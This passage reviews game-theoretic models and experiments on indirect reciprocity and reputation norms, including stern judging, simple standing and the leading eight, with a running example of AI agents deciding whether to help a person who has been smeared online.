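where d is the probability that onlookers mistake a refusal for help. This last error may be deliberate, since refusers have a motive to misrepresent what they did. With all three at 5%, b has to be only 1.23 times c. With b = 5, c = 1 and no other errors, the norms remain stable until refusers can pass off 80% of their refusals as help.

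Staying is stable over the widest range of error rates among the leading eight. Under Staying, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient remains bad, so a bad reputation lasts longer and losing a good one does more harm. If one person in ten is bad and μ = 0.05, a good reputation is worth about 10% more than under stern judging.

Simple standing and stern judging make it no easier for cooperation to start than image scoring does. In Kessinger and colleagues' model of a population of refusers and discriminators, the share of discriminators needed to displace the refusers is the same under all four rules in the first table. With both kinds of error at 5% and b = 5c, it is therefore about 23%, as it was under image scoring.

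### Forgiving sooner

Under the leading eight, a person who turns bad by accident has to wait until their next turn as donor to become good again. Murase and Hilbe considered norms that also update the recipient's reputation. In one group of these norms, donors act as they do under the leading eight, but a bad person becomes good again after a single refusal by a good donor.

This reduces the harm from mistakes. Suppose three errors each occur with probability 0.001: help fails, observers misjudge a donor, and observers misjudge a recipient. Then about 4 in 1,000 meetings end without help under the leading eight, compared with 2.5 to 3 in 1,000 under the more forgiving norms. However, the more forgiving norms are stable only if b is more than twice c.

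This is because recovery is also quicker for people who refused on purpose. After refusing Ben, Ann is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient in her next meeting. If she is the donor, she helps and recovers without losing anything. If she is the recipient, she loses b and recovers. Her expected loss is b/2 instead of b, so refusing leaves her worse off only if b/2 > c.

Murase and Hilbe call this a trade-off between correcting errors and staying stable. At b = 5 and c = 1, a norm can be quite forgiving and still be stable. But leniency doesn't always correct errors faster. At the same error rates, about seven meetings in a thousand end without help under Forgiver and its fifteen relatives, because people who turn bad by accident then refuse others too.

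Observers who recognize justified refusals can also forgive some unjustified ones, and they don't have to get the amount of forgiveness exactly right. If they give a good mark with probability φ to a donor who refused a good recipient, simple standing and stern judging remain stable when errors are rare as long as b/c > 1/(1 − φ). With b = 5 and c = 1, this holds for any φ below 0.8. Generous scoring needed φ to be exactly 0.8, and even then refusers did as well as helpers.

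### Why stern judging wins competitions

Simple standing and stern judging have the same stability condition and keep the same share of discriminators in good standing. But stern judging does better in most simulations in which norms or strategies compete.

Pacheco and colleagues simulated 64 tribes of 64 people. Each tribe had one of the 256 assessment rules, and each person had one of the 16 action rules. In each generation everybody met every other member of their tribe once, and people with higher payoffs passed on their action rules more often. Occasionally tribes came into conflict. In the simplest version, the tribe with the higher average payoff won. The losing tribe's assessment rule then shifted towards the winner's, one entry at a time, and a few members of the winning tribe replaced members of the losing one. Attempts to help and judgements each failed with probability 0.001.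 The researchers ran the simulation 500 times for each value of b, letting each run settle for 9,000 generations and then taking measurements over the next 1,000.

Stern judging emerged whichever kind of conflict the tribes fought. Pacheco and colleagues attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity, since every meeting has one good act and one bad one, and to the ease of losing or regaining a reputation, which takes only a single act. However, they counted results separately for each of the eight entries in the assessment rule, and an entry made it into the final norm if tribes settled on it in more than half of the runs. These counts don't show how many runs stern judging won as a complete rule.

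Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, fixed one assessment rule at a time and let action rules compete within a single population. Stern judging produced the most cooperation at every population size they tried. Simple standing did worse in small populations and caught up in large ones. They attributed the gap to simple standing's leniency towards people who help everybody, who can replace discriminators and then be exploited by refusers.

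Simple standing is lenient towards people who help everybody. With ε = 0.05 and everyone else a discriminator, such a person meets a bad recipient in about 5% of their turns as donor. Under simple standing they lose only the cost of that help, about 0.05 per turn. Under stern judging they also lose the help that a good reputation would have brought them, for a total of about 0.26. Random copying in a small population can easily outweigh a loss of 0.05. *Exact conditions* reports that, averaged over all 15 alternative action rules, people who depart from the norm also lose more under stern judging.

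Santos and colleagues found that cooperation under simple standing rose as execution errors became more common, because the errors gave some people bad reputations, and discriminators could then refuse to help them.

Kessinger and colleagues let people change groups instead of action rules. Each of two groups had its own assessment rule and its own shared opinions, and people moved towards the group with higher payoffs. When the groups are equally large, group 1 grows if

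$$(b-c)(g_{11} - g_{22}) + (b+c)(g_{12} - g_{21}) > 0 ,$$

where g₁₂ is the share of group 1 that group 2 considers good, and the other terms follow the same pattern. With b = 5 and c = 1, the first difference counts four times and the second six times. A group therefore gains more from getting help that it doesn't return than from an equal advantage in how its members treat one another.

Stern judging does well on both counts, and a group that uses it can usually take over from a minority position. Part of this success comes from putting outsiders at a disadvantage. When both groups use stern judging and error rates are 2%, each group thinks well of 97% of its own members and 47% of the other group's. When both use simple standing, the figures are 96% and 90%. A norm that spreads in this contest may therefore lead people in different groups to help each other less.

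### Whether more complicated norms do better

Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, made the recipient's previous reputation available as well as the current one. This gives 65,536 assessment rules and 256 action rules. They simulated all of the assessment rules with 50 people, b = 5, c = 1 and error rates of 1%.

They measured a rule's complexity by the number of terms in the shortest logical statement of when a donor is good. For image scoring, the statement is "the donor helped", which has one term. For simple standing, it is "the donor helped, or the recipient was bad", which has two. For stern judging, it is "the donor helped and the recipient was good, or the donor refused and the recipient was bad", which has four. The most complicated rules have 32 terms.

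Only about 130 of the rules (0.2%) led to help in more than 90% of meetings. Stern judging was the simplest of them, and the more complicated rules did no better. Simple standing had done well when people could use only current reputations, but it no longer sustained high cooperation once they could also act on past ones.

Santos and colleagues call people "enduring" good or bad if their reputation is the same now as it was previously. Under all the successful rules, donors turn good if they help an enduring good person and bad if they refuse one. Good donors stay good if they refuse an enduring bad person and turn bad if they help one. Only four of the leading eight fit this pattern: consistent standing, the fifth norm in the table, stern judging and judging. These are the four under which a good donor who helps a bad person turns bad.

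### Being judged for helping a bad person

Pacheco and colleagues sum up stern judging as "help good people and refuse help otherwise, and we shall be nice ...". If the software company's agent finds that Shambaugh is in bad standing and gives him the hour anyway, everyone who uses stern judging will mark the company as bad. They will also mark the next agent that helps the company as bad, even if that agent has no opinion about Shambaugh.

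Under stern judging, the penalty for helping everybody is modest for somebody who rarely meets bad people. In a population of discriminators with ε = 0.05, a person who helps everybody is bad about 9% of the time, compared with about 5% for a discriminator. But an advice line that answered everyone would be bad about 77% of the time if four in five of its callers were in bad standing. Under simple standing, answering those callers wouldn't damage its reputation.

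This makes stern judging hard to combine with a commitment to help people whatever their record. It also relies on donors and observers agreeing about who is bad. Kessinger and colleagues found that when everyone judges privately, stern judging performs poorly and simple standing does best of the four norms.

The case for punishing such helpers depends largely on the danger that they will multiply until refusers can exploit them. That danger is smaller for an AI agent, because its designer can hold its generosity fixed. With public assessment, simple standing would then give discriminators the same 95% in good standing and tolerate the same error rates, without penalizing anyone for helping a bad person. But the people and other agents around it may copy one another, and if many of them start helping everybody, refusers could begin to spread.

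## Which rules people use in experiments

The models show which rules could keep people helping one another. To find out which rules people follow, researchers have had volunteers play versions of the donation game for real money.

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, found that players gave more often to people who had been generous to others. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes the design. Eight groups of ten Swiss students took part, though The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *‘Science’: An Evolutionary Explanation of Giving* (2000) reports 79 students. A donor could pay 2 francs to give the recipient 4. Everyone used a pseudonym and took six turns as donor and six as recipient. Donors saw every choice the recipient had made so far and knew the recipient could not repay them.

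In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing. If records made no difference, at least seven groups would show this pattern only about 3.5% of the time. Students who seldom gave were the most selective, helping only people with very high scores. But these results fit standing and image scoring equally well.

### Being seen and being talked about

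People help more when they expect others to find out. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* cites an experiment by Engelmann and Fischbacher in which donors helped substantially more when others could see their score. Milinski describes another test, in which 20 groups of six played a public goods game. Players in this game can pay into a pot that the experimenters double and share out equally. Each player had two pseudonyms, only one of which carried over into a donation game. Players paid in much more under the name that carried over.

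In a related experiment, players alternated between rounds of a public goods game and rounds of the donation game. Contributions to the public pot stayed high during this phase, and players who hadn't contributed got less help in the next donation round. Once players learned that no more donation rounds would follow, contributions fell sharply.

Scores worked less well in group games. In *Groups and scores*, Duca and Nax (2018) tried several ways of scoring players, and cooperation declined steadily under every one. One possible reason is that people contributing to a group can't exclude its least helpful members, as a donor can when helping one person at a time.

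People also act on reports from others. In a trust game, a sender can hand over money, the experimenters triple it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. Milinski reports that gossip about a receiver's past conduct strongly influenced senders. But first-hand experience can override reputation. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* reports two studies in which people's odds of cooperating with a partner were 11 and 8 times as high if that partner had cooperated with them in the previous round. Once they had this experience, a partner's good record with other people did not make them cooperate more. Someone who answers a stranger's first email has no such experience, so a bad report about the stranger is likely to carry more weight.

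### Refusing a person who always refuses

Milinski and others designed a 2001 experiment to test whether people use image scoring or standing. Each of 23 groups had six ordinary players and a seventh whom the experimenters had secretly told to always refuse to help. Under both rules, a donor should refuse to help this player, but only under image scoring does refusing hurt the donor's own reputation.

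Over 16 rounds, donors who had met the constant refuser were themselves refused help almost as often as image scoring predicted and much more often than standing predicted. These donors seem to have expected this, since they made up for refusing that player by refusing others less often. People who judge this way would hold Shambaugh's refusal against him even if they thought badly of the agent he refused.

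In 12 of the groups, the experimenters displayed what a recipient had done and how that recipient's own recipients had behaved. In the other 11, they displayed only what the recipient had done. The extra information had no obvious effect. Milinski thinks this is probably because all the players had watched every meeting anyway, so the comparison doesn't show much about how people use such information when they would otherwise lack it.

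### How the price of helping changes the pattern

First-order information is what a person did, and second-order information is the reputation of the person they did it to. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, varied both the information donors had and the cost of helping. Their 192 participants, mostly undergraduates at Penn State University, played 14 rounds and never met the same person twice. A gift gave the recipient $1.25 and cost the donor either 25 or 75 cents, so b was either five or 1.67 times c. Some donors knew nothing about the recipient, some knew only what the recipient had last done as a donor, and some also knew how the recipient's partner in that earlier round had last behaved.

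Without any information, donors still gave 75% of the time when the cost was low and 19% of the time when it was high. Nowak and Sigmund's condition, q > c/b, implies that a self-interested donor should never help when q is zero. Some donors must therefore have helped for reasons other than reputation.

With second-order information, donors helped at these rates:

| What the recipient last did as a donor | Help costs 25 cents | Help costs 75 cents |
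|---|---|---|
| Helped someone who had helped | 91% | 66% |
| Helped someone who had refused | 80% | 49% |
| Refused someone who had refused | 75% | 32% |
| Refused someone who had helped | 50% | 29% |

(The paper's text gives two of these figures the other way round, but the ones in its table fit its averages better.)

At the low price the pattern looks like simple standing, since only people who had refused a helper did much worse than the rest. At the high price it looks more like image scoring, because people who had refused did badly regardless of whom they had refused. The difference between the last two rows isn't statistically significant at either price. Few people refused at the low price, so the 25-point gap there depends on a small number of meetings.

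Second-order information made a record of helping more valuable. When donors knew only what the recipient had done, they gave to past helpers more often than to past refusers, by 11 percentage points at the low price and 13 at the high price. When they also had second-order information, the gaps were 33 points at the low price and 29 at the high price.

These gaps give a rough estimate of how much of its cost a gift earned back. Players mostly alternated between roles, so each choice affected about one later meeting as recipient. At the low price, a gift cost 25 cents. A gap of 11 points in the chance of receiving $1.25 was worth 13 cents, and a gap of 33 points was worth 41 cents. At the high price, even the larger gap was worth only 36 cents, less than half of what the gift cost. By this estimate, a gift earned back its cost only at the low price with second-order information. Yet players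 who gave more tended to end up with less money in every version of the game, including that one. Bolton and colleagues put the average loss from an extra gift at about 9 cents, and think it plausibly came from people passing on gifts they had received, whatever the recipient's record. The condition q > c/b is too optimistic here because it assumes that every informed donor refuses people with a bad record, whereas these donors often helped them.

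### Asking why someone refused

If people care about the reason for a refusal, they should look for it when they can. *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 160 people at two Dutch universities, who played 100 rounds in groups of ten. Helping cost the donor 200 points and gave the recipient 250. Donors always saw the recipient's last three decisions. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could also pick one of those decisions and see the information the recipient had when making it. This was free in six groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

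Donors' requests for information were mostly about refusals (62.5% of requests when the information was free and 87.5% when it cost something). They asked most often about recipients with mixed records, apparently because the record alone wasn't enough to decide whether to help.

The answers made a large difference to donors who asked. Suppose the recipient refused to help Ben, and a donor has a 50% chance of helping the recipient if Ben refused in all three of his displayed decisions. The estimates of Swakman and colleagues imply that this chance would be only about 6% if Ben had helped all three times. Ben's record mattered less when the recipient had helped him. A 50% chance if Ben had always refused would rise to about 73% if he had always helped. Both estimates come only from decisions in which donors chose to ask, so we can't infer much from them about people who don't ask.

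Many players ignored the reasons for a recipient's past choices. The most common strategy was to go by the recipient's own record. Players who used it helped 81% of recipients with three acts of help on display and 4% of those with three refusals. A substantial minority also used the reasons consistently. All but one of them responded to the reason for a refusal, and only one responded consistently to whom the recipient had helped. Swakman and colleagues infer that standing influences people's behaviour more than stern judging does. This mix of strategies matters for theory because most models assume that everyone in a population applies the same assessment rule.

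Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, describe two other experiments with similar results. In Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, most people opened both kinds of information but gave priority to what the recipient had done. If the recipient had helped, they helped too, regardless of who had received that help. Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers*, let donors help, do nothing, or pay to hurt the recipient, and charged them a small fee for second-order information. Among those who helped conditionally, about twice as many relied on first-order information alone as used both kinds. Generosity to strangers was profitable only because players could punish those who didn't help.

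### Judging a donor and helping one

Whom people help in a game depends on both their assessment rule and their action rule. Asking people to rate a donor comes closer to isolating the assessment rule. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) asked people to judge donors in written scenarios. Participants approved of donors who helped, whatever the recipient's record, disapproved of those who refused a good recipient, and were neutral about those who refused a bad one.

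Tateishi and Imada tested whether such judgements depend on group membership. They suspected that people save effort by attending to second-order information only within their own group. They recruited 604 people in Japan online and assigned them to a "Klee" or a "Kandinsky" group according to which painter's pictures they preferred. Each participant rated 16 donors from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). Donor and recipient each belonged to one of the two groups, the donor either gave or refused, and the recipient had either given in the last five rounds or refused in all of them. Before each rating, the researchers checked that the participant had understood the scenario.

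Participants rated refusers about 16 points lower if they had refused a good recipient instead of a bad one. For donors who helped, the recipient's record made a difference of only about 4 points. In ratings of helpers, the recipient's record counted for 6 points more when donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's group than when both belonged to the other group (95% credible interval 3.3 to 8.8). Group membership made no clear difference to how participants rated refusers, so the results supported only half of the hypothesis. Tateishi and Imada had preregistered the hypothesis, but they replaced the planned analysis with a different one.

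Tateishi and Imada also asked participants whether they would give money to each donor. Participants were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, with odds about three times as high. This contradicts both the theory and the participants' own ratings. Tateishi and Imada suggest that Japanese participants may dislike people who are too generous, but they say they have no clear explanation. Such a dislike also wouldn't explain why participants preferred donors who had helped a generous recipient to those who had helped a selfish one. The result is a reason not to assume that people help those they rate highly, but the choice was hypothetical, so the study needs repeating with real money.

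Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the neutral judgement departs from theory, in which observers must call a justified refusal good. But this depends on how a neutral judgement affects an existing reputation. If it leaves the reputation unchanged, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good and a bad donor stays bad, while any act of help makes the donor good. These are the assessments of standing, the first of the leading eight. If a neutral judgement instead lowers a good reputation, donors have a reason to help everybody, as under image scoring. Tateishi and Imada's scenarios can't show which of these happens, because each describes only a single act by the donor.

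### Memory, price or moral view

In all these experiments, people respond to whether someone helped, but their response to whom that person refused varies much more. One explanation, proposed in the 2001 paper, is that keeping track of everyone's past partners is too much work. Players in that experiment had to follow many meetings while also playing themselves. Tateishi and Imada's participants only had to judge one donor at a time, with the facts in front of them, and they did use the recipient's record. That fits the explanation, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Limited memory also can't fully explain the results of Swakman and colleagues' game, where players could see the reason for a refusal with one click, yet many still judged others only by whether they had helped.

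The evidence that price matters is more direct. Judging from the numbers of decisions in Swakman and colleagues' regressions, donors asked for a reason a little over half the time when it was free, but only about one time in nine when it cost 5 points, just 2.5% of the cost of helping. But price can't explain why Okada and colleagues' participants gave second-order information less weight, since they had already opened it.

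Another reason, according to Milinski, is that second-order information is often missing. A single gap in the record can make it impossible to tell whether a refusal was justified, but someone with an image score of +15 still has a good score if an observer missed a few of their choices. People may have learned to use scores because scores work even when records are incomplete.

None of this explains why people who know that a refusal was justified still give the donor no credit for it. Participants in the rating experiments got the information for free and didn't have to remember it. They may think that refusing to help a selfish person is permissible but not admirable. Milinski notes that, similarly, people gain reputation by rewarding others but not by punishing them, even when the punishment is deserved. Tateishi and Imada summarize another scenario experiment, in which people saw helping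 a bad recipient as more generous than helping a good one but less socially appropriate, and a single good or bad mark can't record both opinions.

How people judge such cases may also depend on what their group has agreed. Bolton and colleagues cite the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, who wrote to one another about the honesty of their overseas agents. The merchants agreed never to hire an agent who had cheated one of them. If that agent later traded on his own account, other agents could cheat him, and the merchants wouldn't count it as cheating. The merchants had made the exception for bad recipients an explicit rule, so agents didn't have to guess how they would be judged.

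## How a wrong reputation spreads

In most of these experiments, everyone who looked up a player saw the same record, but agents that search the web may read different things. Suppose one company's agent has read only MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh and thinks he is bad, while another company's agent has read only Shambaugh's own account and thinks he is good. Both then find out whether the software company from the earlier example gave him the hour he asked for.

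Whether they will now disagree about the software company too depends on the assessment rule they share and on what the company did. Call the agent that thinks badly of Shambaugh the critic and the other one the supporter:

| Assessment rule | The company helps Shambaugh | The company refuses him |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Agree (both: good) | Agree (both: bad) |
| Simple standing | Agree (both: good) | Disagree (supporter: bad, critic: good) |
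| Stern judging | Disagree (supporter: good, critic: bad) | Disagree (supporter: bad, critic: good) |
| Shunning | Disagree (supporter: good, critic: bad) | Agree (both: bad) |

The supporter gives the same marks under all four rules, because the rules differ only in how they mark actions toward bad recipients. The critic's marks depend on the rule. Under image scoring, the critic's opinion of Shambaugh doesn't matter, so the two always agree. Under simple standing, the critic gives the company a good mark whatever it does, so they disagree only if it refused to help. Under shunning, the critic gives it a bad mark whatever it does, so they disagree only if it helped. Under stern judging, the critic gives it a good mark for refusing and a bad mark for helping, so they always disagree.

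The disagreement can spread further when the company itself needs help. Under stern judging, it passes to every donor along the chain. Under simple standing, it stops at the first donor who helps, so the chance that it passes from Shambaugh to a donor is the chance that the donor refuses him. If everyone is a discriminator and help never fails, that chance equals the share of people who think badly of him. Under shunning, the disagreement passes to the donors who help him instead, so the chance is 98% when 2% of people think badly of him and 75% when 25% do.

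A smear that everyone believes is therefore less dangerous to bystanders than one that half of them believe. If all observers think badly of Shambaugh, then under simple standing or stern judging they will all agree that the company was right to refuse him. If a share p of observers thinks well of him, two observers picked at random disagree about him with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when opinion is evenly split. Shambaugh is still worse off the more people believe the smear.

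### The image matrix

The grid of private opinions from the first section is called the image matrix. Each row holds one person's opinions of everybody, and each column holds everybody's opinions of one person. When someone acts as a donor, only that person's column can change, and only in the rows of people who saw the act. Under any rule that depends on the recipient's reputation, these observers judge the donor partly by their own opinion of the recipient, so a mistake in the recipient's column can spread to the donor's.

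Take four people who use stern judging and think well of one another, except that Dan has wrongly marked Ben as bad. Everyone sees every act and nobody makes another mistake. Carla helps Ben. Ann, Ben and Carla approve, but Dan sees her helping a bad person and marks her bad. Dan then meets Carla and refuses her. He thinks this was right, while the other three see him refusing a good person. The matrix now looks like this, with 1 for good and 0 for bad:

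| | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's opinion of | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's opinion of | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carla's opinion of | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dan's opinion of | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One wrong entry has become five. If Ann now helps Ben, Dan will mark her bad as well, and no later act can repair the split between him and the other three. They will refuse to help Dan, which he will count as refusing a good person, and he will refuse to help them, which they will count the same way. When they help one another, Dan will still mark them bad, because he will see bad people helping bad people.

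Under simple standing, Dan would have approved of Carla for helping Ben. Only Ben's entry would have been wrong, and Dan would have corrected it the next time he saw Ben help anyone.

None of this can happen under public assessment, but *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes public assessment as a strong idealization.

### Why stern judging ends in coin tosses

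Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, analyzed the image matrix of a large population of discriminators who all use stern judging. In their model, q is the share of people who see each act. They wanted to find r, the long-run share of entries that are good.

Pick a donor, a recipient and an observer at random. Let r₁₁ be the probability that donor and observer both think well of the recipient, r₁₀ that only the donor does, r₀₁ that only the observer does, and r₀₀ that neither does. Then in the long run

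$$r = (1-\varepsilon)\left[(1-\mu)\,r_{11} + \mu\, r_{10}\right] + \varepsilon\left[(1-\mu)\,r_{10} + \mu\, r_{11}\right] + (1-\mu)\,r_{00} + \mu\, r_{01} .$$

The first bracket covers help that reaches the recipient. Observers who think well of the recipient approve of it, and other observers approve only by mistake. The second bracket covers help that fails, which looks like a refusal, and the last two terms cover deliberate refusals. People who missed the act keep their old opinion, so q cancels out of this equation, but q still affects how often the donor and the observer agree.

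If everyone sees everything and judges it correctly, the donor and observer never disagree, so r₁₁ = r, r₀₀ = 1 − r, and the other two are zero. The equation becomes r = (1 − ε)r + 1 − r, which gives r = 1/(1 + ε). At ε = 0.05, r is about 95%, as before.

At the other extreme, hardly anyone sees any given act, so people form their opinions independently. Then r₁₁ = r², r₁₀ = r₀₁ = r(1 − r) and r₀₀ = (1 − r)². This turns the equation into a quadratic with two solutions:

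$$r = \frac{1}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r = \frac{1-\mu}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-2\mu)} .$$

If there are any errors, the second solution is above 1 (it is 1.11 when both error rates are 5%). A share can't exceed 1, so the only possible share is one half.

Between these extremes, Uchida and Sasaki needed another equation for the probability that two observers both come to think well of the same donor. Combining the two equations again gave a quadratic with one solution at 1/2 and another above 1, which is impossible for a proportion. So if even a few people miss an act, or observers occasionally misjudge one, stern judging ends with exactly half of all opinions good, and better accuracy doesn't raise that figure.

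There is a simple way to see why. Leaving errors aside, an observer who uses stern judging thinks well of a donor exactly when the two of them have the same opinion of the recipient. A good reputation under this rule therefore shows only that the donor and the observer agreed about somebody else. And the rule never settles a disagreement, as the table of critics and supporters showed. Suppose everyone sees every act, and let D be the probability that two observers disagree about a given person. After each person has been a donor once more,

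$$D' = (1-m)\,D + m\,(1-D), \qquad m = 2\mu(1-\mu),$$

where m is the probability that exactly one of the two makes a mistake. A mistake turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse, so D keeps rising until there is as much of one as of the other. At μ = 0.01, it reaches 25% after 17 rounds and 43% after 50.

Uchida and Sasaki simulated 100 people under almost ideal conditions. Everyone was good at the start, 99% of them saw each act, and μ was 0.01. After 50 meetings, the image matrix showed clear stripes, meaning nearly everyone had the same opinion of any given person. After 5,000 meetings, or about 50 turns as donor for each person, the stripes had gone and the matrix was disordered.

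With b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 0.05, discriminators in such a population earn 1.9 a round on average, compared with about 3.6 when opinions are public. A refuser who joins them earns 2.4, because half the population considers the refuser good too. Reputations no longer reflect how people behave, so they no longer keep refusers from earning more than discriminators.

Missing information doesn't always do this. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, a donor might not know the recipient's score, but no two donors had opposite scores for the same person. Uchida and Sasaki suspect that stern judging might cope better with such gaps, because public information can repair a mismatch. They also warn that false rumours that reach people individually could make stern judging collapse.

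### What private judgement costs under each rule

Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, wrote down equations for the same four rules and for Staying, with public and with private assessment. In the private version observers revise their opinions one at a time, so two people's opinions of the same discriminator end up independent. Solving the equations for a population of discriminators, with both kinds of error at 5%, gives these shares of good opinions:

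| Assessment rule | Public assessment | Private assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 34% | 34% |
| Simple standing | 91% | 76% |
| Stern judging | 91% | 50% |
| Shunning | 34% | 5% |

Image scoring loses no cooperation when assessment is private, because observers never use their opinion of the recipient. Simple standing loses less than stern judging because most meetings still end in help, and observers who disagreed about a donor tend to agree that the donor is good after seeing help. Shunning does badly whether assessment is public or private. When it is private, a donor is unlikely to get a good mark unless the donor and the observer agree that the recipient is good.

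The Staying rule drops from about 90% to 34%, the same as image scoring. Under this rule, only people who think well of the recipient judge a refusal, and they count it as bad, so a donor who refuses somebody for a reason others don't share gets no credit from anyone.

Morsky and colleagues' main result is that reputations always settle at one stable set of values for any fixed mix of discriminators, unconditional helpers and refusers. Most earlier models had assumed this without proof. A wave of false accusations therefore can't permanently lower the share of good opinions under these rules, because the share will return to the value set by the rule and the error rates. The one exception is under Staying, where nobody can become good if nobody is good already, but a few good reputations are enough to start a recovery.

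### A few people with very bad reputations

An average of 76% good opinions could mean that about three quarters of observers think well of each person, or that some people are widely liked and others widely disliked. In *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) calculated how good opinions are distributed across a population of discriminators. In their model, everyone sees every act and judges it independently. Donors sometimes refuse when they meant to help, or help when they meant to refuse, and observers sometimes record the wrong mark.

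Under stern judging, everyone ends up with about half of the population thinking well of them and half thinking badly, whatever the error rates. Under image scoring, people fall into two equal groups. With both error rates at 10%, nine observers in ten think well of anyone in the first group, and one in ten thinks well of anyone in the second. Observers agree under this rule, but a person's group depends only on their last act. Under shunning, about 80% of people have the approval of only one observer in ten.

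Approval is most uneven under simple standing. At the same error rates, the formulas imply that about 71% of people have the approval of 90% of observers, 10% have the approval of 76%, and 13% have the approval of only 18%. The rest fall between 18% and 90%.

The people at 18% had refused somebody popular. Suppose nine in ten observers think well of Shambaugh, but the software company's agent is one of the few that believed the attack, so it refuses him. Those nine in ten see the company refusing a good person and mark it bad. The wrong opinion therefore hurts the company as well as Shambaugh. If another company then refuses the first one, most observers consider the refusal justified, and 76% think well of the second company. A donor who refuses the second company drops below one half again, and the swings continue along the chain, each smaller than the last.

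Some people have worse reputations under simple standing than anybody has under stern judging, even though simple standing gives a good mark in every case where stern judging does and in one more. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki call this result apparently paradoxical. Most people have good reputations under simple standing, so those who refuse to help one of them by mistake stand out.

### Which of the leading eight survive

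So far everybody has followed the same norm. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested whether the leading eight still hold off refusers when people keep their own records. The donor and recipient always observed the donor's act, and each other person observed it with probability 0.9. Each observer mistook help for refusal, or the reverse, with probability 0.05. Unlike an assessment error, this mistake doesn't change how the donor is judged under simple standing when the recipient is bad.

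They first fixed everyone's strategy and put 30 followers of one norm together with 30 unconditional helpers and 30 refusers. Over two million meetings, they tracked what the followers thought of each type. In a separate simulation with 50 people, b = 5 and c = 1, people could switch between the same three strategies. They usually copied someone who was earning more, and very rarely tried a strategy at random. The table shows how often the followers thought well of one another and of refusers, and how much of the time the population followed the norm:

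| Norm | Followers judged good | Refusers judged good | Share of time the norm prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| Consistent standing | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| Simple standing | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| Fourth norm | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| Fifth norm | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
| Stern judging | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Staying | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| Judging | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Four of the eight norms almost vanished: simple standing, the fourth and fifth, and stern judging. All four give a good reputation to a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient. A refuser can therefore become good by refusing another refuser, and this gets easier as refusers become more common. Once refusers had taken over, followers of these norms couldn't re-establish themselves.

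Judging prevailed half the time, but only because its followers came to think badly of everybody, helped nobody, and so earned the same as refusers.

Under the standing and staying rules, the population went through the cycle that Nowak and Sigmund had found, from followers to unconditional helpers to refusers and back. Refusers were the hardest of the three to displace, so they dominated the population about two thirds of the time or more.

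Only consistent standing persisted. Like stern judging, it allows the donor one right act in each meeting, but it requires a bad donor to help a bad recipient, which stern judging forbids. Even so, its followers thought well of one another only 57% of the time. When everyone followed it and misread more than 5% of acts, fewer than 70% of meetings ended in help. Hilbe and colleagues also found a rival that could invade when b was between about 1.5 and 5 times c. The rival differs from consistent standing only in condemning good donors who refuse to help bad recipients.

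The table partly supports Kessinger and colleagues' preference for simple standing under private assessment, since followers of the rule have the highest opinion of one another. The rule's weakness is that it lets refusers regain a good reputation.

Cooperation was highest when people experimented more, trying a random strategy between 1% and 10% of the time. Followers of standing and staying could then coexist with unconditional helpers for long periods, although refusers could still occasionally take over from these mixtures under both norms. Followers of standing and staying think well of unconditional helpers about 95% of the time, more often than they do of one another.

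### How long one disagreement lasts

Hilbe and colleagues also studied the effects of a single mistake. In their model, everyone uses the same norm and starts out thinking well of everyone else, except that one person thinks badly of one other. From then on, everyone sees every act and nobody makes another mistake. The researchers proved how likely the population is to return to complete agreement and how the time this takes grows with the number of people, N.

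For 50 people, their formulas give roughly these figures:

| Norms | Chance of recovery | Meetings until recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Standing, simple standing | Certain | About 50 |
| Fourth norm, staying | Almost certain | About 50 |
| Consistent standing, fifth norm | Certain | 140 to 160 |
| Stern judging, judging | 98% | 175 |

In fifty meetings among 50 people, each person is the donor once on average. Under the first four norms, a person who is wrongly thought bad usually just has to wait for that turn and help somebody. Under the other four, helping a person whom somebody thinks is bad creates a new disagreement about the helper, which the population also has to clear up. The time needed grows in proportion to N for the first four norms and to N log N for the other four.

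Under stern judging and judging, one in every N mistakes is never corrected. The population then ends up like Dan and the other three, with one person against everybody else. A mistake leads to one further refusal on average under these two norms, but typically to none under the four fastest norms if the population is large.

Under all four fast norms, a good donor may help a bad recipient and stay good. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* identifies the same judgement as the key to recovery speed in a model where reputations and help both vary by degrees. In that model, when observers miss some acts, the main effect is slower recovery, and whether cooperation is stable doesn't change. If observers barely adjust their opinions to what they see, or donors barely adjust their help to their opinions, cooperation remains stable only if helping brings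 a larger benefit relative to its cost.

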